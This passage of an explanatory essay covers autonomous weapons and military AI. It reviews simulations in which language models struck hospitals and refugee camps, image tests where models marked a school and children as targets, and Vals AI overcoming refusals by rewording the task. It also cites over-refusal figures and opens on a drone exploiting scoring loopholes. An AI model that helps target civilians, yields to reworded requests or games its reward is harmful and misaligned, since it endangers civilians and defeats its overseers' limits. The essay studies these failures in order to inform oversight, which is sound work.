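The penalty closes only one of the two loopholes. Both exist only because the drone attacks unless it is told not to. If it needed a fresh approval for every attack, it could not score after destroying the tower. But such a drone would no longer be autonomous, and enemy jamming would also stop it from attacking.

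Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a general-purpose model, not a weapon, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

### Ninety simulated conflicts

Outsiders can rarely test a weapon's software, but they can test commercial language models of the kind armies have begun to use to help plan operations and propose targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 because their makers had US defence contracts.

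In each simulation, six copies of one model each ran a fictional country during a crisis in the air. The crisis lasted 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Half of these actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and *dual-use* targets such as power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three settings that differed only in the name of the region: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

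Drinkall used two legal measures and two moral ones:

- The *civilian target rate* is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation. Such strikes appear to breach distinction.
- The *dual-use target rate* is the same average for dual-use targets, which may be lawful to attack.
- The *mean simulated casualty value* is the average number of civilian deaths expected from each civilian or dual-use strike.
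- The *maximum simulated casualty value* takes the deadliest such strike in each simulation and averages those figures.

Drinkall calculated the expected deaths for each type of target by averaging the deaths in three historical attacks, which gave 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential city.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
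| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The percentages in the top row give the share of simulations in which any of the six countries struck a civilian target at least once. Together, the countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4% of that maximum. That is still alarming, since one deliberate strike on a hospital would be a war crime.

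Gemini-2.5 made significantly fewer civilian strikes than LLaMA-3.1, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either on this measure. GPT-4o was significantly less likely than LLaMA-3.1 to strike any civilian target at all, and its mean and maximum casualty values were lower. Across all three models, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped after one answer would have missed some of the worst behaviour.

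The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but it did affect some models' dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 made 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 made 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Most other regional differences were not significant, but a modest bias could easily go undetected with only ten simulations per region.

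Very different sets of targets can have the same mean casualty value. Ten strikes on railway stations average 30 expected deaths, and so do nine strikes on power stations and one on a hospital. Drinkall warns that the values are useful only for comparing models, and that a menu on which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. The menu also named every target plainly, such as "refugee camp", so the test measured which targets the models chose to attack, not how well they could recognise them.

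### Legal tests of newer models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical problems based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military lawyers wrote checklists of the legal constraints. The *compliance score* is the share of those constraints that a model's plan met.

| Model | Type | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Large, commercial | 92.0% |
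| GPT-5.4 Pro | Large, commercial | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large, commercial | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large, open | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large, open | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Large, open | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small | 31.0% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate targeting of civilians 19%. The models usually broke a constraint because they overlooked it, and seldom after naming it. Asking five of the models to reason step by step before answering was an easy change to make, but it raised compliance by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

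The small models matter most for weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only its onboard computer. Engineers often shrink models further by storing their numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance fell by three-quarters, from 31.0% to 7.5%, while its score for tactical quality fell by about two-fifths. An army could therefore approve a full-sized model and then field a compressed version whose compliance has fallen much more than its tactical quality. Even the compressed models rarely answered within five seconds.

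Contradictory reports lowered scores more than missing ones did. Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of it with conflicting reports. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict, so an enemy would have good reason to supply such reports.

How often a model refused was a poor guide to its legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude's answers complied with the law more often. The commercial models refused the problems linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any problem set in the former Soviet region.

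Three of the nine language models tested also marked the answers. On a sample of 27 problems, they agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. That is good enough to tell a score of 92% from one of 31%, but the order of the top few models could easily be wrong.

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, reports a test of AI models using images. The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The models marked targets in drone images, most of them computer-generated, and in real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. In a third exercise, they reported whether people were visible below a drone and then saw the results of simulated strikes.

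The models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or wounded soldiers as targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes another case, in which Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children, simulated explosives hit them, and the model then refused to continue.

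Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half the models identified targets when first asked. Vals AI could usually overcome a refusal by describing the task differently.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told reporters that these uses clearly break its rules, that it was adding safeguards, and that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy or compliance with the law, so its figures are not error rates for a weapon. The figures also do not explain the real American strike that hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians. Investigators traced that strike to an overlooked note from an analyst and computer systems that did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

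Changes between versions may matter more than the models' ranking. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Vals AI's researchers connect Claude's change to Anthropic's rewritten principles of January 2026, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The new principles may explain the change, but the models also changed in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

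General-purpose models are too slow and too large to steer most drones. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers see a more immediate danger in using them to label combat video for training smaller recognition models. If the large model labels a stretcher party as infantry, the smaller one will learn to do the same. Tests that use the same labels will then score its mistakes as correct.

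### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A model that works by statistical inference will always make some errors, as Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues. Testers therefore have to estimate how often it fails. Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is

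(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%, chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A perfect record over 3,000 trials therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at that confidence level is 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about |
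|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

A single failure in 3,000 trials would weaken the limit to about 1 in 630. Shoker and Dorsey say that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. People approved those strikes, but a weapon that failed once in 1,000 attacks would have failed about 13 times in a campaign of that size.

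The trials also have to be independent. If testers take 3,000 images from 30 flights, and the images from each flight share the same weather, terrain and vehicles, they may have little more than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10.

Above all, the result holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Eight conditions, such as light, weather, terrain, season and crowding, with four settings each, combine in 65,536 ways, and testing each combination 3,000 times would take almost 200 million trials. A simulator could run that many, but the result would depend on how closely the simulator resembles a war, and its designers cannot include tricks the enemy has not yet invented.

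An enemy can also deliberately create the conditions in which a weapon fails. A weapon may fail once in 1,000 trials because it always fails in one rare situation, such as low sun behind smoke. An enemy who discovers this can make smoke every evening, and the weapon will then fail far more often than it did in the trials. Road traffic is different because other drivers aren't looking for ways to make a car's software fail.

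Test results from before a model is retrained or compressed don't count toward the new version, so testers would have to start again, perhaps every few weeks in a war where both sides keep adapting. They would also have to test the people who use the model. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when officers under pressure have seconds to judge each of its thousands of outputs.

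An army can make its test results more relevant by using the weapon only in places like those where it was tested. If testers tried a recogniser only in open desert, a handwritten rule can keep the weapon inside a stretch of desert and switch it off after an hour. The rule works only while the weapon can determine its location, which jamming can prevent.

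## How much control people keep in practice

*Human control* is the ability of responsible people to foresee, limit and stop what a weapon does. A commander who confines a weapon to a stretch of empty desert has some control over it without approving any of its shots, while an officer who approves every strike may have very little if he has only seconds for each one and no way to check what the software tells him. An army's official procedures are a poor guide to how much control anyone had in a particular battle. Evidence from recent wars is a better guide, though much of it comes from anonymous officials, manufacturers and enemies.

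### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work this out. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a neighbour collapse in the street and know that he ought to help, but be unable to go out, so his behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its crew and their procedures as one such process and set two conditions for control over it.

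*Tracking* means that the whole arrangement responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what would happen if the facts were different. For an attack on a house, it would run like this:

- If children were inside, the system would register them, and the attack would stop if the commander's reasons ruled out killing them.
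- If no children were inside, the system would register that too.

A weapon can have a perfect record and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers may know the weapon's limits but assume that only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander may accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, no one person understands both.

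On this account, putting a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may just press a button whenever a light comes on. Control also doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions. Control makes someone criminally responsible for such an attack but doesn't prevent it. WGCU reports that Ukrainian civilians describe being hunted with drones as they shop or go to school, and people steer those drones by remote control.

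The theory is vague because it requires only a response to the "relevant" reasons on a "sufficient" number of occasions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different norms may disagree about whether a weapon qualifies. The theory is therefore more useful for working out where control broke down than for certifying a weapon in advance.

### Human judgment and human control

Since 2012 a US Defense Department directive has required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Drafts from the Geneva talks refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and governments still dispute the wording.

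A person can exercise judgment entirely before launch, but control also requires some power over what happens afterwards. Suppose an officer studies a valley all morning, concludes that every radar in it is military, and launches a munition with no radio link. She has exercised judgment but can't call the munition back. Now suppose an analyst can veto any strike but has only twenty seconds to consider each one. He has almost no basis for deciding which strikes to stop.

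The officer's conduct could be acceptable under the American wording, but the analyst's arguably should not be. The draft's "and" requires more from the officer, for instance a limit on where and for how long the munition may search. Neither wording sets a minimum level of supervision. This is reasonable because a ship's missile-defence gun needs less supervision than a drone over a town, but it lets each government judge its own compliance.

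### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its flight fitted a very broad set of criteria. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query, probably because of a fault on board. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it the wider air picture. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, having been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

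In the F/A-18 case, the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", and that the battery then fired by itself because it was in automatic mode. If so, people took part in the engagement without anyone deciding to shoot. This is a failure of tracing, because the people giving orders did not understand how the machine would respond to those orders.

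The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were in the air. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths. It recommended more human oversight.

The misclassifications are well documented, but the claim that a more sceptical crew would have saved the Tornado is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. Either way, the crew had the formal power to hold fire and did not use it.

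### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the fighting in Libya the year before, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 hunted down retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel wrote that these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Many news outlets took this to be the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

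The report does not establish that. It places the Kargu-2 in Libya and describes heavy losses from drones in general, but it does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. Its language is also ambiguous. The panel wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" the convoys, which suggests a pilot. A drone with terminal guidance would not need a data link either, even though its operator would have chosen the target.

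STM, which makes the Kargu-2, had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, but its chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. Both claims served the company, the first commercially and the second diplomatically. Records from the drones might show which mode their operators used, but nobody has published any. The drones may have attacked autonomously in Libya, but the evidence shows only that the weapon was there and what the panel believed it could do.

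### What jamming does to a radio link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remotely controlled weapons. The drone sends video to a pilot, who sends commands back. A jammer drowns out these signals with radio noise, and it works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from the pilot. The drone is also flying low by then, so hills and buildings may block its signal. The pilot often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, when he most needs it.

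The researcher Blanchard explains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomy solves this problem. Armies have a large incentive to adopt it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that had needed five to ten drones for each hit would need fewer than two.

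How much control the operator loses depends on what the drone does when the link fails.

| When the link fails, the drone | What the operator has decided | What the operator can no longer affect |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes or flies home | Not to attack without a link | Where it comes down |
| Continues to the marked target | Which vehicle to attack | Whether to stop if the crew surrenders or a bystander appears |
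| Searches for another target | The type of target, and perhaps the area | Which vehicle it hits, and who is nearby |

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in about 18 seconds. If it flies that distance on its own to a truck its pilot has just marked, little can change, and the pilot keeps most of his control. He gives up far more control if the drone searches a district on its own for twenty minutes. Jamming also undermines the common assurance that a person will supervise an autonomous weapon and stop it if necessary, because the order to stop travels over the link being jammed.

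Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Jammers can't block the cable's signal, so the pilot keeps the video feed until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits range, and can snag or break.

Accounts conflict on how far autonomy had gone by late 2026. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says both sides use AI for data processing and target selection. Blanchard writes that autonomous weapons cause daily casualties in the war. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says armies are now deploying them, for example in Ukraine. But WGCU reported in November that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used there.

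Some of this disagreement is probably about what "autonomous" means. A campaigner may call a drone autonomous if it steers itself through the last 500 metres, while a reporter may call the same drone remotely controlled. It is not autonomous on the Geneva chair's reading, because the pilot selected the target.

Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and choose targets by itself, using an American-made processor. Captured drones can show what hardware the V2U carries and perhaps what its software can do. They are weaker evidence of how often Russian crews let it choose targets, and the claim comes from Russia's enemy. Terminal guidance is well documented on both sides, but regular attacks on targets that no person has selected are still mostly an inference.

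### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Even when nothing interferes with the link, people can approve targets too quickly to assess them. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the early weeks of the war. According to his report, officers often checked only that the target was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

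At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. The officers said the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names before relying on the system and found that about 10% were wrong. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it would have had little or no connection to an armed group. Confirming that a target was male would have caught few of these mistakes, which reportedly included relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name.

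The officers' 10% was the share of names on the list that were wrong. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* mistakenly calls it a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people who are marked. In a population of more than two million, a 10% false positive rate would have put about 200,000 innocent people on the list.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful to attack.

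The two accounts are partly compatible, because software that combines intelligence about people could produce a ranked list of suspects, whatever its owner calls the software. They do conflict over whether analysts examined the evidence. Several officers' testimony is serious evidence that some did not, but nobody outside has published the approval records, so the 20-second reviews may not be typical of the whole war. The number of people who died because of Lavender's errors is also unknown.

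Tech Brew reports that a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year previously. That is about 730 times the old rate. An army that did not expand its reviewing staff to match would have to spend less time on each target or leave most of them unused.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and stop looking for evidence against them. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a suggestion that other evidence contradicts.

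In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to prompt them about an event, participants who had it missed more events than those without it. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. The experiment did not involve soldiers or killing, but officers under fire have less time to check a computer's recommendation and may have no second instrument to check it against.

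A high approval rate can be a sign that human reviewers are missing errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects only 20. Even if all 20 rejections are correct, the reviewer has approved 80 wrong targets. An army could measure this in exercises by adding false targets to the list and counting how many its reviewers catch. It could then find out how much time they need, which would be better than requiring human approval and assuming that it works.

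### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI on a much larger scale against Iran in 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that an officer can identify a target, choose a unit and a munition, and order the strike from the same program. Maven also included Anthropic's Claude. Before the war, the two together produced hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).

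American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and averaged about 340 a day over the first 38 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks (cited in Al-Monitor, 2026).

No published figure gives the time a person spent approving each strike. The opening rate works out at one target every 86 seconds, but this is not a review time, since many people worked on the list and much of the work came earlier. The average time available is

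review time = (reviewers × hours each worked) ÷ targets

The number of reviewers is not public, but if five people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked 12 hours, they would have 3.6 minutes per target. Fifty people would have 36 minutes. The US military's claim that AI cut days or hours of work to seconds refers to processing, not approval. Vision of Humanity reports a figure of one decision every 3.6 seconds, which was a goal for an exercise. At that rate, the 20 soldiers who used Maven in the exercise would each have had 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally.

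The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most specific evidence about time. People involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that in past wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and check how they fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that people always make the final decision on whether to attack (Sandboxx, *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). His command declined to discuss whether AI had played a part in the strike on the Minab school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Cooper may well be right, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that operators had so little time to review targets that meaningful control became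 increasingly hard to ensure (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

The Minab strike shows how approval can fail. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown its separate walls and entrances for years. The school was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some officers expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said that identifying flaws in the intelligence was not its responsibility and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Each side thus relied on the other to check the intelligence, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's programmers and commander do.

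Others think AI had little to do with the school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that the compound was a fixed site, probably on a target list the military had built over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the strike looked like a targeting failure, not an AI malfunction, though he had no inside knowledge.

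The outdated record is well documented, and it could have misled an army that used no AI. The investigators' account supports the inference that slower work would have exposed the error. The Pentagon had also cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. A person familiar with the work said that Palantir later added a function that looks for facts that would disqualify a target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. Software can therefore strengthen a review if an army asks for such functions.

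Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies seldom ask. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can make the same error faster. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased after its introduction, though that alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

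Speed also has benefits. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI reportedly cut the time it took to get aircrews intelligence about threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An army has good reason to speed up warnings more than strike approvals, because a premature warning does a pilot little harm, while a mistaken strike can't be undone.

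### Control without approving each shot

If approval can mean so little, perhaps armies should focus on the decisions they make before launch. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that a commander who properly follows NATO's targeting procedures can keep control of an autonomous weapon even if no one approves the final attack. Peter Asaro and others argue that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

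Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the principle that control does not require anyone to be near the attack in space or time. They draw a comparison with a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The car can still be under control if cyclists have a separate lane, because it never encounters the situation it handles badly.

Limits on area, time and target type work the same way. Suppose a munition hunts armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres of farmland for two hours, and it attacks 5% of the tractors it meets. Two tractors are there at the start and three more arrive every hour, so the munition meets eight and makes 0.4 wrongful attacks per mission on average. If the tractors are evenly spread and the commander confines the munition to two square kilometres for ten minutes, it meets 0.25 on average.

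| Limits | Tractors met per mission | Wrongful attacks per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km² for two hours | 8 | 0.4, or two in five missions |
| 2 km² for ten minutes | 0.25 | 0.0125, or one in 80 missions |

The risk falls by a factor of 32 with no improvement in the software. Restricting the munition to targets that no farmer owns, such as military radars, would lower it further. These limits also keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, as long as the munition can still determine the time and its position.

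Someone who watches a valley for an hour and then releases a munition to operate there for ten minutes may have more control than an analyst who approves 180 targets in an hour, because she knows what is in the valley, while the analyst relies mainly on the software's output.

But the limits are only as good as the information they are based on. The Tomahawk missiles that hit the Minab school had fixed coordinates and a target that people had approved, about as narrow a limit as an army can set, but the planners were wrong about what stood there. A commander also can't control where frightened civilians will run in the way a road builder can keep cyclists out of a lane.

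Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think Roorda also expects too much of commanders. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, how easily the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators understand it. A general may be unable to weigh all this even if official procedures require it. The limits preserve control only if someone has the training and time to set them well, and a force trying to hit 1,000 targets in a day will be short of time at that stage too.

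## Whether rival states can trust each other's firing rules

An army can test its own weapons on a range, read their code and punish anyone who tampers with them. Its enemy can do none of these things, so a general may have excellent reasons to trust his own weapons but no way to give the other side reasons to trust them. Trust in one's own weapons depends mainly on how well they perform, while trust in a rival's promise also depends on what the rival would gain by breaking it and whether anyone would find out.

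### Why a missile is easier to inspect than a rule

Cheating on a firing rule is harder to detect than secretly building long-range missiles. Extra missiles require factories, launchers and storage sites, which satellites or inspectors may find, while changing a firing rule requires only a new file. A drone that spares ambulances has the same wings, camera and explosive as one that doesn't, so an inspector can't tell them apart by looking. Reading the code would show only what the drone carried that day, because its owner could load another version that evening. If the rule was learned from data, the inspector would also have to run thousands of tests.

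Showing the rule would also help the enemy defeat it. For example, an enemy who knew exactly which radar signals Harpy attacks could alter its own signals. An honest state therefore has as much reason to hide its code as a dishonest one, so a refusal to show it does not reveal whether the state is honest. In Geneva, Turkey rejected any duty to share source code or training data, as one would expect from either kind of state.

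In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and mountings under the wings, but around 40 countries already own such drones and will not give them up soon. Altmann quotes a US national commission on AI, which judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons "is currently technically unverifiable".

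Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take only a software switch. They were more hopeful about detecting large programmes, because they expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing that a state would struggle to hide. That was plausible in 2013, but an army that already flies thousands of camera drones at the front can now test a new version there, and an outsider might notice nothing unusual.

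### A game between two states

Suppose two hostile states each choose whether to keep a restrictive firing rule or drop it. The table shows both states' scores for each outcome, with the first state's score before the rival's.

| | Rival keeps its rule | Rival drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its rule | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State drops its rule | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival keeps its rule, the state gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it, perhaps because weapons without the rule fire sooner and at more targets. If the rival drops its rule, the state gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. The state therefore does better by dropping its rule whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both drop their rules and get 1, when both could have kept them and got 3.

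The score for dropping the rule alone might fall from 4 to 2 if other countries stopped selling parts to whichever state dropped its rule first. If the other scores stayed the same, a state whose rival keeps the rule would get 3 for keeping it and 2 for dropping it, so neither state would gain by dropping it while the other kept it. But it would also be stable for both states to drop the rule, because a state that kept it alone would get 0 instead of 1.

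Which of these results follows depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will keep the rule with probability *p*, it can expect

- 3p from keeping its own rule
- 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from dropping it

Keeping the rule is better if *p* is above one half, so inspections that raise each side's confidence in the other can preserve the rule. With the original scores, dropping the rule is worth 3*p* + 1 and keeping it is worth 3*p*, so dropping it is better however trustworthy the rival is. Inspections then help only if a state caught dropping the rule loses something as a result.

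A state that breaks its firing rule may lose the rival's restraint. Suppose the original scores are monthly, the war lasts another year, and the rival drops its own rule as soon as it notices the cheating. A state that never cheats collects 36. A state that cheats from the start and goes unnoticed for *n* months collects 4n + (12 − n), or 12 + 3n, which exceeds 36 if *n* is more than 8. Quick discovery therefore protects the rule, but less so as the war nears its end, because the rival has less time to retaliate.

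The scores are invented and reflect only what the two governments care about. Firing rules exist largely to protect civilians, so a government indifferent to the other side's civilians may value mutual restraint at much less than 3.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a state, and getting caught costs it 50. If the state keeps its gain even when caught, and the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth

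10 − 50p

This is negative only if *p*, the chance of being caught, is above 0.2. That threshold depends heavily on the penalty.

| Penalty for being caught | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 100 | More than 10% |
| 50 | More than 20% |
| 20 | More than 50% |
| 10 or less | No chance is high enough |

The penalty of 50 is doubtful in a war because the enemy is already doing what it can to hurt the side that cheats. Most of the penalty would have to come from neutral countries or from courts after the war, and a powerful state may expect to escape both.

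False accusations weaken deterrence further. Suppose inspectors catch 40% of cheats but also wrongly accuse 25% of honest states, and every state they accuse receives the penalty. A cheat then expects 10 − 20 = −10, while an honest state expects −12.5. Cheating is again the better choice, even though the inspectors catch twice the 20% that would be needed without false accusations. To deter cheating, the detection rate must exceed the false accusation rate by more than 20 percentage points.

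### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspectors cannot find out what a drone might do, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking what it has done. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons, and imagined a treaty that bans such weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. Each state would have to show that a person had ordered each attack, in six steps:

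1. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands given, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. Software computes a *hash* of this record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, and nobody can work back from it to the contents.
3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores the hash and the time.
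4. A similar box on the weapon logs when it fired, and receives the console's hash over the radio link straight afterwards.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time and collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
6. If an attack later looks suspicious, the state hands over the record. The inspectors compute its hash again and compare the two.

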